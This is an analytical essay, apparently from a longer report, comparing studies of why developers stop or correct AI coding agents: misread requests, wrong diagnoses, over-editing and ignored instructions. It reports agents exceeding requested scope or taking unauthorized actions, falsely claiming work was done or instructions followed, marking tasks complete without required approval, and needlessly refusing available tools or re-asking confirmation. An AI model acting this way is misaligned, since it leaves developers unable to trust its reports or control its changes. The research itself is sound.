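Half of the remaining respondents used coding agents daily, and the median respondent had used them for a year. About 64% of those who named a country lived in the United States, and 79% of all respondents often used Claude Code. The sample isn't a random draw from all developers, and the researchers don't claim it is. With 203 respondents, the gap between 54% for a wrong approach and 51% for excessive changes is about six people, so the order of those two reasons could easily be reversed in another sample.

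The survey could have recorded three reasons for the README developer's stop. She would surely have ticked "misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction". She might also have ticked "changed more than requested", and perhaps the option about a risky command if she worried about what the installation would do to her machine.

### Why the percentages cannot be merged

The four sets of figures can't be combined into a single range, such as "between 27% and 65% of stops come from misunderstandings", because the 27% is a share of episodes and the 65% is a share of people.

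Suppose ten developers use an agent for a month. Six stop it once each because it misunderstood the task. A seventh has a slow connection and stops it 54 times because it hangs. In a survey, 60% of these developers would give misunderstanding as a reason and 10% would give slowness. In a log of their 60 stops, misunderstanding accounts for 10% and slowness for 90%. Both descriptions are correct, but nobody could calculate one from the other without knowing how often each developer stopped the agent.

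Shares of interruptions and shares of complaints would be easier to combine, if the same researchers had applied the same categories to both in one group of sessions. The combined share of a reason would be a weighted average. SWE-chat's rates of 4.5% for interruptions and 45.7% for pushback give weights of about 0.09 and 0.91:

combined share = 0.09 × share among interruptions + 0.91 × share among complaints

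If slowness made up 17% of the interruptions and nobody complained about it afterwards, it would account for only 1.5% of the combined total. A reason that matters to people watching a run can therefore look negligible in an average dominated by finished turns. This calculation applies Anthropic's 17% to SWE-chat's users, so it is only an illustration.

The categories don't match well enough for a real calculation. Anthropic's "missing technical context or corrections" overlaps with at least three symptoms in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, and no one has published a way to divide it among them.

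A case can also have several labels, which makes the shares overlap. The judge gave 30% of the episodes two or more symptoms, so the symptom shares add up to 131%. The five published shares in the survey add up to 239%. An episode in which the agent broke an instruction and then claimed to have followed it counts towards both symptoms, so adding their shares (38% and 23%) would count some episodes twice.

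### Which reasons each method misses

Some reasons are missing from a classification because they are rare, but others are missing because the method had no way to record them.

| Reason | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues | *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* | *From Delegation to Action Approval* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The run is slow or stuck | Own cluster | No label of its own | Outside the definition unless it breaks an instruction | Time or budget on the list, share not given |
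| The developer has enough help or wants to take over the next step | Two clusters | Not pushback | Outside the definition | Not among the reasons reported |
| The developer changes her mind | Own cluster | Counts as a correction | Outside the definition if the agent did what she first asked | Not among the reasons reported |
| The agent misreports its own work | Not among the five clusters | Falls under general labels | Own symptom | Separate question about agent problems |
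| The agent is about to run a dangerous command | Not among the five clusters | No label of its own | No symptom of its own; damage has a separate axis | Own option |

All the log-based methods have trouble with developers who say nothing. If the README developer had pressed Escape, written the file herself and closed the program, Anthropic's sample could still have included the interruption, but Claude would have had to infer the reason from the agent's commands alone. SWE-chat would have counted an interruption without a reason if she had committed some of the session's work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* excludes silent rejections and manual edits from its definition. The paper predicts that this will hide small coding errors more than violated instructions, because a developer can quickly fix a typo in her editor but has to tell the agent to stop ignoring a rule.

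The second filter in that study also removes some of the stops an analyst would most like to understand. About 13% of the rejected records, or roughly 1,800, were rejected because the session had ended before the agent could finish. This is fair to the agent, which can't complete a task after the developer has left, but the developer may have left because the run was going badly. The filter treats that departure the same way as a timeout.

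In the survey, developers can report reasons they never typed when they stopped a run. However, the survey covers only people who currently use coding agents, so it misses anyone who stopped runs so often that they gave up on agents altogether.

### The overall order of reasons

Despite these differences, the most frequent reason in each ranking is some form of the agent doing something other than what the developer wanted. Among interruptions it appears as missing context or corrections, among complaints as broken instructions, and in the survey as a misunderstood task or wrong direction. Developers seem to step in over the direction of the work more often than over its speed or dangers.

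It is much less clear whether agents misunderstand their instructions more often than they disobey them. Misunderstanding ranks first in the survey, but among the complaints, broken instructions are more common than misread intent (38% versus 27%). The survey's reported options don't include an agent ignoring an instruction, so a developer who had that problem would probably have ticked "wrong direction" or "changed more than requested". The complaints are better evidence because their codebook separates the two. Broken instructions are the most common complaint about both IDE and CLI agents. When the researchers repeated the whole process on 500 sessions with a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, the distribution of symptoms was close to the original.

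Below first place, the ranking of reasons depends on when the developer steps in. Slowness ranks second among interruptions, which happen while the developer is waiting for the agent. False claims about the work and faulty code rank third and fourth among complaints, which makes sense because an agent usually reports success at the end of a turn and the developer then tries the result. In the survey, about a third of developers selected dangerous commands and about a third selected forbidden files, far fewer than selected misunderstandings. These figures don't mean that such stops are common.

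## Misunderstood requests and wrong approaches

A developer who complains that an agent misunderstood her may mean that it misread her request or that it misunderstood how her code works. The two look much the same to her, because in both cases the agent is working on something that won't solve her problem. Rewording the request can fix a misreading, but it won't help an agent that has traced the problem to the wrong file.

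*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* used an LLM judge, which found misread intent in 26.95% of episodes and a wrong diagnosis of the project in 11.56%. These figures cover complaints, usually made after a turn had ended, so they don't show how often either error leads a developer to interrupt a run.

### Telling the two errors apart

The judge had to decide whether the agent misunderstood the developer or the technical situation. An analyst can make the same distinction in a transcript by asking whether the work would have satisfied the developer if everything the agent believed about the code were true. If so, the agent misread the code. If the work does exactly what the agent said it would and the developer still doesn't want it, the agent misread the request.

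Baumann and colleagues describe a session in which the agent kept changing the wrong animation parameter despite the developer's corrections, without checking its assumptions before each edit. The agent presumably misread the code and was wrong about what that parameter controlled. The LLM judge that rated sessions in SWE-chat gave this one 10 out of 100.

SWE-chat's pushback labels don't distinguish between an agent misunderstanding the request and misunderstanding the system. The codebook's examples of a "correction" include "I said X not Y", which responds to a misunderstood request, and "actually the API uses POST not GET", which responds to a mistake about the system. An analyst would have to relabel the corrections to find out which error is more common in SWE-chat.

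It also helps to ask where the agent could have found the fact that would have prevented the error.

| Where the missing fact was | Likely error | What the developer's next message tends to contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only in the developer's head | Misread request | A new detail about what she wants |
| Earlier in the conversation | Lost context or an ignored instruction | A repetition of something she had already written |
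| In the project's files, or in the output of a command the agent could run | Misread code, perhaps because the agent acted too early | The same error message again, or a fact about the code |
| On a system the agent couldn't inspect | Misread system, which reading more files might not have prevented | Output from that system |

Neither method works on every record. An agent that acts without explaining itself leaves nothing to compare with the developer's correction, which is partly why the README stop discussed earlier remains ambiguous. A message such as "still wrong" could refer to either a misunderstood request or a wrong approach. One episode can also contain both errors, as when an agent misreads a request and then looks for the solution in the wrong part of the code.

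### What developers leave unsaid

In 44.10% of the misread requests, the developer had left something important out of the prompt. These omissions account for about 1,900 episodes, or 12% of all episodes in the study, so they lead to about as many complaints as wrong diagnoses do.

In one such episode, a developer working on a page of trending memes asked, "could we paginate?" The agent agreed and said it would change the API to support pagination and make the page scrollable. It then built infinite scroll, which loads more items as the user moves down the page. The developer next asked how to navigate to the next page. The agent replied that the page already had infinite scroll, so there was no need to navigate manually.

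The feature apparently worked as the agent had described it, so this was a misread request, though it is less clear who was at fault. The agent's first interpretation was defensible, because a programmer may use "pagination" for an API that delivers data one page at a time, and the agent mentioned scrolling before it built anything. But many people who ask for pagination expect page links, and the agent could have checked whether other lists in the project had them. Its second reply is harder to excuse, because the developer had by then asked about a next page, which removed most of the ambiguity, and the agent told her why she didn't need one.

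The study attributes 44.10% of misread requests to "underspecified instruction", meaning that the request left room for interpretation and the agent filled the gap incorrectly. Because the definition includes the agent's wrong guess, the figure doesn't measure how often developers are to blame, although the name suggests that they are. It also doesn't measure how often vague requests fail, since nearly every request leaves something out and there is no complaint to count when the agent guesses correctly.

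The codebook defines a misread request as one that left room for interpretation, yet the judge named an underspecified instruction as the cause in fewer than half of these episodes. In the rest, the judge named another cause or could not determine one. The true share caused by underspecified instructions could be noticeably different, because the judge's cause labels are less reliable than its symptom labels.

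Developers sometimes leave out details about the project, such as which file is involved or what error they saw. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 developers at work and surveyed 99 others, all with at least three years of professional experience. Twelve of the 13 and 43 of the 99 said that prompts need clear context and explicit instructions. One respondent supplied filenames, variables and error messages to keep the agent's changes small. The work of supplying these details can cancel out the benefit of delegating. A respondent in *From Delegation to Action Approval* complained of spending more time "explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions".

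Developers also leave out their standards, perhaps because they don't think of them until they see code that falls short. Two of the developers Huang and colleagues observed had given the agent permanent rules on readability and test-driven development. The most common type of user in SWE-chat is the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout a session and corrects how the agent carries it out. Baumann and colleagues found far fewer "mind changers", who switch goals midway: 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the committed code, and 8.0% of other sessions. These percentages are rough, because the model that assigned the types matched the human labels in only 69 of 100 sessions. Still, many corrections seem to concern unstated standards for an unchanged goal.

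Developers can't reasonably be expected to write everything down in advance, since some preferences only become clear once they see a result. An agent is more clearly at fault when it could have found the missing detail in the project, or when a wrong guess would be hard to undo. Of the surveyed developers, 57% want agents to pause when instructions are ambiguous.

### Acting on a wrong diagnosis

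A wrong diagnosis means the agent misread the code, the problem or a system's behavior. The most common cause, at 41.01%, was "premature action", or acting before looking closely enough at the project.

In one published example, a developer's build failed on Netlify, a service that builds and hosts websites, and she pasted the error into the chat. The error came from ESLint, a program that checks JavaScript for likely mistakes. It named a variable that the code set but never used, and gave the file and line. An unused variable normally produces only a warning, but the build was configured to treat warnings as errors.

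The agent replied that the files mentioned in the error no longer existed in the project, and wrongly concluded that Netlify was using an outdated configuration. The agent had not misread the request, since it and the developer agreed that the goal was a successful build.

The developer cleared caches and added placeholder files because of the agent's theory. When she ran the build again, she got errors about the same files, which showed that those files were part of the code Netlify was building. The unused variable was still there. She lost time, and the excerpt doesn't show whether anyone fixed the build.

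The judge chose "cannot determine" as the cause, which is reasonable because the quoted messages don't show whether the agent searched for the filename, an obvious first step. The case looks like premature action, but the agent might have looked in a folder that didn't contain the files while Netlify was building a different version of the project. To decide, an analyst would need the tool calls before the agent's reply and the version of the code that Netlify used.

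The judge did choose premature action in an episode about a function called normalizeYear. A developer asked for more test cases, and the agent wrote one that expected the function to move certain years into the previous century. The test expected 1961, but the function returned 1936. The agent had apparently assumed a rule that the function didn't follow. The researchers treated the test as the mistake, although the quoted messages don't rule out a bug in the function.

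The judge labeled the symptom in that episode "faulty implementation" because the agent had written an incorrect test. But the agent had also misread existing code, so wrong diagnosis is probably more common than the measured 11.56%. Premature action appears in 11.11% of all episodes, and fewer than half of those also have wrong diagnosis as a symptom.

Wrong diagnoses became a smaller share of all episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. The share of misread requests also fell overall, but not within IDE or CLI sessions taken separately. The overall fall probably reflects the growing proportion of CLI sessions, where misread requests make up 24% of episodes, compared with 28% in IDE sessions. The number of episodes per developer message also declined, so both errors may have become rarer. One possible explanation is that agents improved more at reading code than at guessing what a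 developer has left out, but the developers and the tasks also changed during this period.

### Overcomplicated solutions and defaults

An agent's solution can meet the request but be far more complicated than the developer wanted. In the survey, 41% of developers said they often encountered over-engineered solutions, and 65% had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. These figures are impressions from people who use several agents, and they don't show how often complexity leads developers to stop a run.

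No comparable figure exists for session logs, because the codebook of *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* has no label for overcomplication. An overcomplicated solution counts as a misread request if the developer never mentioned simplicity, and as a violation of an explicit constraint if she asked for minimal code. It may also count as scope creep if the additions amount to new features. Anyone looking for such solutions in the published data would have to search under all three labels.

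In one episode, a developer asked for a script with minimal code, but the agent added checks for edge cases in data that had already passed validation. It probably did so because such checks are often good practice. The researchers attributed this to a "default-driven override". In other episodes, an agent refused to use an available language model because the agent's own knowledge was out of date, or declined to take a screenshot although it had access to Playwright, a tool that controls a browser.

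Default-driven override is a cause in 2.44% of episodes, or roughly 390. That figure covers only cases in which the developer had stated her preference and the agent still followed its default, so it doesn't measure how often agents' habits cause trouble. If the developer hadn't asked for minimal code, the same unnecessary checks would have counted as a misread request, probably caused by an underspecified instruction. Before advising a developer to be more specific, an analyst should check whether she had already stated her preference.

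### Interruptions at the plan stage

A developer can catch a misread request before the agent edits anything. If an agent in plan mode proposes infinite scroll and the developer wants page links, she can see the mismatch just by reading the plan. A wrong diagnosis is harder to spot this way. A plan to clear Netlify's cache would look sensible to anyone who didn't know that the files still existed, and they would discover the mistake only when the next build failed.

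In SWE-chat, a plan submission is the last tool call before 14.7% of interruptions, although plan submissions make up only 0.1% of all tool calls. These interruptions stop the agent mid-run, unlike the complaints in the preceding figures. Baumann and colleagues interpret them as developers deciding to redirect the agent before it changes any code.

Alternatively, the software may log a refused plan as an interruption. When a developer declines a plan through the normal approval prompt, the transcript would record the same marker as if she had pressed Escape during a test run. The figure would then partly reflect how the software records refusals.

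The agent waits for an answer after it submits a plan, so under both interpretations a developer who stops it there has usually seen the plan and not accepted it, whichever key she pressed. It is still unclear whether these stops should be counted with those made while the agent is actively working.

The contrast between 14.7% and 0.1% also exaggerates how unusual these stops are. Most tool calls finish quickly and need no response, whereas after submitting a plan the agent waits for the developer's decision. The share of submitted plans that end in an interruption would be more informative, and SWE-chat's totals allow a rough estimate. Claude Code accounts for about 69% of sessions. If it also accounts for 69% of the 229,000 prompts, an interruption rate of 4.5% gives about 7,100 interruptions, and 14.7% of those is just over 1,000. The dataset contains 2,966 plan submissions, so about a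 third of them would have ended in an interruption.

A third is a lot, given that developers can also send a plan back through the approval prompt. This makes it more likely that some ordinary refusals appear in the data as interruptions. The estimate is crude because Claude Code users may write more or fewer prompts per session than others, and some interrupted turns contain no tool calls. A researcher could settle the question by refusing a plan in each available way in a test session and checking which refusals leave an interruption marker in the transcript.

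A developer may also refuse a good plan because she wants to add a detail, or because she wanted only the plan and intends to write the code herself. If the agent revises its plan and resubmits it, one task can produce several refusals. It would be safer to leave plan refusals out of a count of stops during active work, which lowers SWE-chat's interruption rate from 4.5% to about 3.8% of turns.

### How developers notice a wrong direction

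Logs show when a developer objected but rarely what she was looking at when she noticed the problem. Huang and colleagues could see more of this because they watched each of their 13 participants for 45 minutes, working on their own tasks and explaining their thinking, and then interviewed them for 30 minutes. They ran the observations and the survey between August and October 2025. The results describe what developers did but don't measure how often they interrupted the agent or pushed back.

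Many participants reduced the risk of a misread request by deciding on the approach themselves. Of the 11 who were creating new features, eight wrote their own plans, two revised a plan drafted by the agent, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it. One participant gave the agent a long prompt but told it to "do just step 1", so that it wouldn't act on the rest too soon.

What participants watched during the run depended on how well they knew the subject. Nine who worked within their expertise carefully reviewed every change, which gave them a good chance of spotting a wrong diagnosis in the code itself. Three others worked on unfamiliar tasks and didn't necessarily read the code, but they closely followed the agent's decisions and the program's output. Two of them rejected dependencies the agent proposed installing, and the third used a debugger to track down faulty generated code.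 A developer in unfamiliar territory can still recognise a suspicious decision, but may have to run the program to discover a wrong diagnosis.

The participants also checked the agent's work by testing the interface manually, reading diffs and running command-line tests. These methods mostly reveal errors after an edit, and they are easier to rely on when the result is visibly broken. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 39% of developers reported often getting output that was plausible but incorrect, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. An agent can therefore continue in the wrong direction for several turns even when the developer is paying attention.

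The observations help show how people supervise agents, but 13 participants are too few to estimate how common each habit is. Twelve of them came through the researchers' networks, and all knew someone was watching. The 99 survey respondents came from GitHub projects related to AI, so they were probably more enthusiastic about agents than most developers.

### Guidance before the first edit

If a developer can see that an agent is about to take the wrong approach, just before its first edit seems a good time to step in, because the agent has investigated the problem and there is no source code to restore. *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested guidance at this point, with an AI model in place of the developer.

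The main coding agent was Qwen3-Coder, a fairly small open model. It worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks based on real GitHub issues in Python projects, and on a similar set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages. Tests determine whether each repair succeeds.

The agent first explores the project as usual. When it first tries to edit a source file, the PAUSE software blocks the edit and sends the task and the transcript so far to a second model, the planner. The planner can't open files or run commands. It writes one plan with the likely cause, the code to change and the intended repair. The software adds this plan to the conversation as a user message. The agent then continues from where it stopped, and may follow the plan or propose the same edit again.

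With GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner, PAUSE raised the share of tasks solved in the SWE-agent harness from 50.2% to 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 28.3% to 43.0% on the multilingual tasks. The gain on Verified was slightly larger in the OpenHands harness (45.4% to 62.2%) and smaller in the Pi harness (37.0% to 43.0%). A competing method, in which a model reviews the run repeatedly, solved 67.6% in SWE-agent. Its lead over PAUSE was not statistically significant, and its planning cost about nine times as much.

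A second experiment helps separate the effect of the pause from the effect of the advice. Patel and colleagues restored each of 223 failed runs to a point shortly before its first source edit and let the same agent continue under different conditions.

| What the agent received | Failed runs that then succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 9 (4.0%) |
| A message asking it to reconsider its last reasoning step | 13 (5.8%) |
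| A plan written by the agent's own model | 12 (5.4%) |
| A plan written by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 (13.9%) |
| A plan written by GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 (35.4%) |

Stopping the agent and asking it to think again barely helped. Results improved much more when a much stronger model explained what was wrong and how to fix it. If this carries over to people, a developer who interrupts to name the right file would probably help the agent more than one who asks "are you sure?"

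Bad advice can also ruin a run that was going well. Patel and colleagues resumed 178 runs that had originally succeeded. Ten failed when the agent continued without a plan, ten failed with plans from GPT-5.6 Sol, and 26 failed with plans from a weaker model. A developer who redirects an agent based on a wrong diagnosis could presumably do similar damage.

The evidence about timing is much weaker than the evidence about advice. An experiment on 161 failed runs compared giving the agent a plan at four different points. The agent recovered 56 runs when it received the plan after its last reasoning step before the first source edit, 50 when it received the plan immediately before that edit, 43 after 20% of its actions, and 50 after 90%. The differences between the first result and the other three were not statistically significant. The live version of PAUSE intervenes immediately before the first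 edit, which is easy for software to detect, but the experiment doesn't establish that this is the best moment to intervene.

Agents also seem to go wrong for reasons other than editing too soon. In 476 recorded runs by Qwen3-Coder that included a source edit, the first edit came after a median of 60% of the agent's actions. The agent had usually spent a long time reading files and running commands before that, but still failed on roughly half of the tasks. Some agents evidently gather plenty of information and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

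The issues and their fixes are public, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have seen some of the fixes during training. That would make its plans better than those it could write for a private project. A stronger coding agent might also gain less from a planner than Qwen3-Coder did. Most comparisons used one attempt per task, and the software missed edits the agent made through shell commands.

The experiment is also much more informative about wrong diagnoses than about misread requests. Each task came with a written issue and fixed tests, and there was no developer who preferred page links to infinite scroll but hadn't said so. A planner that sees only the task and the transcript can correct the agent's theory about a bug, but it has no more information than the agent about what a developer forgot to say.

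## Changes nobody asked for and instructions not followed

A developer may reject a change even when the agent understood both the request and the code. The agent may have done more than she asked, which is scope creep, or broken a rule she had stated. Both can produce the same edits, so an analyst has to look for the rule in the conversation to tell them apart.

In one case from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, a developer wanted a minimal SQL change to let one column hold empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. The researchers classify this as a broken instruction because the developer had set a narrow limit. Without that limit, the same workflow would have been scope creep, or possibly good practice, since many teams make every database change through a migration.

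The LLM judge found scope creep in 10.20% of episodes (roughly 1,640) and broken instructions in 38.33% (roughly 6,180). These are developers' complaints, usually made after a turn has ended. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports that 51% of surveyed developers intervene over excessive changes, mostly mid-run. Those interventions could involve either problem, because the survey didn't ask whether the developers had told the agent to limit its changes.

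### Questions treated as permission

Scope creep follows two main patterns. The agent either adds unrequested infrastructure or architectural changes to a narrow task, or treats a question as permission to edit.

A developer working on a presentation asked, "why is slide 2 showing landscape". The agent changed the whole document to a 4:3 aspect ratio and reported the problem as fixed. It called the new format portrait, although a 4:3 slide is wider than it is tall. The developer replied that she wanted the whole presentation in 16:9 landscape, so somebody had to undo the edit before looking into slide 2 again.

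The judge labeled this episode both scope creep and misread intent, a combination that occurs in 39.29% of scope creep episodes. The two are hard to separate because "why is this broken?" often means "please fix it". Under the codebook, an extra change is scope creep if the agent knew what the developer wanted and chose to do more, and misread intent if the agent believed she wanted the change. The log seldom shows what the agent believed. An agent that writes "while I'm here, I'll also update the exporter" has recognised that the update goes beyond the request. If it updates the exporter without comment, either label could be right, and much of the overlap probably reflects this uncertainty.

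Scope creep is surely more common than its 10.20% share of complaints suggests. The study's second filter rejected about 2,060 records because the agent did something the developer hadn't asked for but the developer didn't visibly object. That is more than the number of scope creep episodes the study kept. Some of these developers may have undone the change without comment or never noticed it, and others may have welcomed it.

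### Measuring unrequested edits

To measure excess editing, a researcher needs to know how small the change could have been. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) inserted one or two small errors into each of 400 working Python functions, so the minimal fix is to reverse those errors. For half the functions, that fix changes a single token, such as a name or an operator.

Their main measure compares two distances from the faulty function:

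excess = distance to the model's version − distance to the minimal fix

The distance is the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace, divided by the token count of the longer version. An excess of zero means the model changed no more than the minimal fix did.

In one task, a function had a boundary error that could be fixed by changing one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input validation, type conversion and handling for missing values. Its version and the one-line fix passed the same five tests. Among the models that always passed this task, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, so the task didn't require that much code.

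Zhu and colleagues also tested a short instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible. Average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of functions repaired correctly rose by 2.3 percentage points. However, the ordinary prompt was to "fix and complete" the function, and the word "complete" may have caused some of the additions. The models also worked on isolated functions averaging about ten lines, a much simpler task than coding agents have in real projects.

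Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied whole projects in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* They collected 7,660 successful runs of GitHub's Copilot CLI with 18 models. Most came from SWE-bench Verified, the set of Python repair tasks also used to test PAUSE, and the rest from DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks in five languages. They split each final change into blocks, reverted one block at a time and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as needed if the tests failed without it.

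On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the project's own developers, but 0.86 times as many in code alone. The method couldn't grade edits to test files. Of those edits and the unneeded ones combined, 61% were tests, 13% were documentation and 21% were code. On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's change were unneeded, compared with about 14% in the developers' own changes. On DeepSWE, the figure was about 20% for agents and slightly higher for developers.

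A large diff is weak evidence of scope creep until someone has looked at its contents. The comparison with developers is less certain than the difference in size, because it reverses under a stricter check that also examines untested behavior. But that check uses the developers' changes as its reference, which favors the developers. Goel and colleagues studied only runs that solved the task. They work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

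### A three-line fix across nine files

Suppose the developer of the billing application asks an agent to correct a discount that rounds down when it should round to the nearest cent. Changing three lines in one function would be enough, but the agent reports success and presents changes to nine files.

| Files | What the agent changed | What the developer has to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pricing module | The fix, plus new checks on the function's input | Whether existing code passes input that the function now refuses |
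| New helper module | A general rounding function, which the fix now uses | Whether it handles refunds and other currencies |
| Invoice, refund, report and export modules | Their own rounding, replaced by the helper | Whether any of them relied on the old result |
| Settings file | An option for the rounding method | Whether the default is right |
| Test file | New tests for discounts | Whether the expected amounts are correct |
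| README | A paragraph on rounding | Whether it is true |

She can read the three-line fix in a minute or two. The invoice, refund, report and export modules will take most of her time, because each has its own requirements and the export may have to match another company's system. She can't approve these edits just because they look harmless. Goel and colleagues ran extra checks on most of the unneeded code blocks in their data and found that 89% changed what the program did.

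In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 55% of developers had difficulty reviewing large or multi-file changes, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with code from agents.

Her alternative is to reject the extra work and ask for the three lines alone. This is cheaper when

*s* + *p* × *c* < *r*

where *r* is the time needed to review the extra work, *s* is the time needed to get and check the smaller fix, *p* is the chance that the extra work was needed, and *c* is the cost of discovering this later. If review takes 25 minutes, the smaller fix takes 4 and a later discovery would cost an hour, she should reject the extra work when *p* is below (25 − 4) / 60, or 35%. These numbers are invented, and a mistake in a billing system could easily cost more than an hour.

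Extra edits are sometimes part of the fix. The refund module might have been adding a cent to compensate for the faulty discount. If the developer kept only the three-line fix, refunds would be a cent too high.

Goel and colleagues give a rough estimate of how often this happens. Among code blocks outside every function that the project's developers had touched in their own fix, they calculated that 62% weren't needed to pass the tests. The remaining 38% is close to the invented threshold of 35%, but it probably overstates the need for wider edits. If someone reverts only the new helper module, the corrected discount function calls missing code and the tests fail. The method would therefore count the helper as needed, although the three-line fix could have worked without it.

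The developer could also interrupt the agent when she sees it open a second module. She would have less to read and undo, but she would be judging the wider change before knowing why the agent was making it. Stopping the agent when its own tests first pass would save little. Goel and colleagues replayed 3,031 runs up to that point and found that the changes already contained 98% as many code blocks as the final versions. Nearly all the unneeded code came from steps in which the agent wrote or revised the fix, and only about 4% came from abandoned debugging experiments.

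If the run has already ended, the developer can ask the agent which edits the fix depends on. In a similar test, models reviewed their own changes and dropped what they couldn't justify. About two-thirds of the code blocks they dropped were unneeded, but they found only 35.5% of all unneeded code. Automatic removal guided by the agent's and the project's tests found 67.3%, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and about 11% of the changes it trimmed no longer solved the task. Asking is worthwhile because it takes a minute, but she would still have to read the remaining edits.

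### Extra work that developers may want

Tests make up most of the extra edits on SWE-bench Verified, and there is good evidence that they are useful, so a developer who rejects all extra files would lose some protection against bugs. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in code that agents had changed. The agents' added tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the existing regression tests in the same files. The added tests also caught 22.7% of the bugs that the benchmark's own tests had missed.

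Extra code is harder to defend on the same grounds. In one case from *Adversarial Review* (2026), an agent had to add an option to a table writer in Astropy, an astronomy library. Working alone, the agent solved the task with a 24-line change. When a second agent reviewed the plan, it asked what would happen if a user called the read function separately. The first agent then removed an existing setting and added a read function. This 32-line version failed the hidden tests.

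The reviewer's question was sensible, since people who write tables in a format usually want to read them back, but the paper treats the additions as unnecessary. The problem may instead have been that the added function was wrong. One case is not enough to tell whether the mistake was widening the task or doing so badly.

Developers who dislike unrequested changes may still want agents to tell them about issues outside the task. Among survey respondents who intervened over such changes, 59% wanted the agent to check in when it left the original plan, compared with 34% of other respondents. If the agent had mentioned the duplicated rounding code and offered to replace it, the billing developer would have had most of the benefit without any extra files to read.

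### Instructions that agents don't follow

Many broken instructions concern how the agent works rather than what it builds. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* describes developers who told agents to reuse an existing to-do list, or to mark tasks as done only after explicit approval. Some agents kept marking tasks as done without approval even after repeated complaints. The code may be good, but the developer can no longer use the list to see which work she has checked. Other agents were too cautious and kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them not to. A few broken instructions led to lost data.

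In 73.68% of episodes with a broken instruction, the judge chose "instruction-following failure" as a cause, but that label doesn't explain why the agent didn't follow the instruction. A popular explanation is that as a session grows, the model gives more weight to recent messages than to earlier instructions, even though the instructions are still in the context. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes this as a consistent problem in sessions of more than 15 tool calls, and its remedy is to insert reminders during the run.

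McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested the idea in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. Each session began with a coding task. In most sessions, the project's CLAUDE.md file, which Claude Code reads at the start, contained an instruction to begin every function with the comment "// @tracked". The agent never added this comment in sessions without the instruction, so each occurrence shows that the agent followed it.

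The odds that the agent would include the comment fell by about 5.6% with each additional function it wrote. At that rate, an agent that included the comment in 95% of first functions would include it in about 89% of fifteenth functions. The real decline was less regular. It appeared in only two of the three tasks with many functions, and half of the first omissions came by the fourth function. McMillan noticed the trend during the analysis and had not set out to test it.

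Neither the length of the instruction file, between 25 and 500 lines, nor the position of the rule within it made a detectable difference to compliance. The task mattered much more, with a gap of 26.2 percentage points between redesigning a sidebar and building an analytics page. Shortening an instruction file may therefore not improve compliance, at least for simple rules like this one.

Agents may stop following prohibitions sooner than requirements. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) found that one model's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while the model continued to include a required incident number in every response. Three of the four models with detailed results showed this difference, but all the rules concerned formatting, so it is unclear whether compliance with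 an instruction like "don't edit the export module" would fall at the same rate.

Stating a limit still reduces unauthorized actions. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 76 harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder, with and without a passage defining what the agent was allowed to do. Removing the passage raised the share of runs with unauthorized actions from 0.0% to 17.1% with one model and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The effect was much smaller in a larger set of tasks that also varied the wording and the files. For the first model, it shrank to 2.6 percentage points, so the earlier figures are better read as the benefit under favorable conditions.

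### Why terminal sessions have a larger share of broken instructions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* finds broken instructions in 49.49% of complaints about CLI agents and 32.26% of complaints about IDE agents. But developers complain less often in CLI sessions, with 0.051 complaints per message compared with 0.132 in IDE sessions. Multiplying these rates by the shares gives roughly 0.025 complaints about broken instructions per message in CLI sessions and 0.043 in IDE sessions, so the higher CLI share doesn't mean that CLI agents break instructions more often.

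| Complaint | IDE, per 100 developer messages | CLI, per 100 developer messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broken instruction | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Misread intent | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Faulty code | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Scope creep | 1.5 | 0.4 |

Complaints about broken instructions are about 40% less frequent in CLI sessions, but complaints about faulty code are about 86% less frequent. Broken instructions make up a larger share of CLI complaints because the other complaints fall more. This doesn't explain why complaints about broken instructions fall less.

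Session length is one possible reason. CLI sessions have a median of 5 developer messages, compared with 3 in IDE sessions. The longest 5% of CLI sessions have at least 59, compared with at least 25 for IDE sessions. If instructions lose their effect as a session goes on, this would happen more in longer sessions. The judge named lost context as a cause slightly less often in CLI sessions (4.18%) than in IDE sessions (4.37%), which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Many logs would show no sign that an instruction had lost its effect, and the judge would then choose "instruction-following failure".

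Developers may also give CLI agents more rules. They use these agents for deployments and version control, where rules such as "ask before you commit" are common. In CLI sessions, 31.03% of the episodes that caused damage affected the state of the project, such as its branches or live site, compared with 12.70% in IDE sessions. This difference fits the explanation, but no one has counted the rules developers set in each kind of session.

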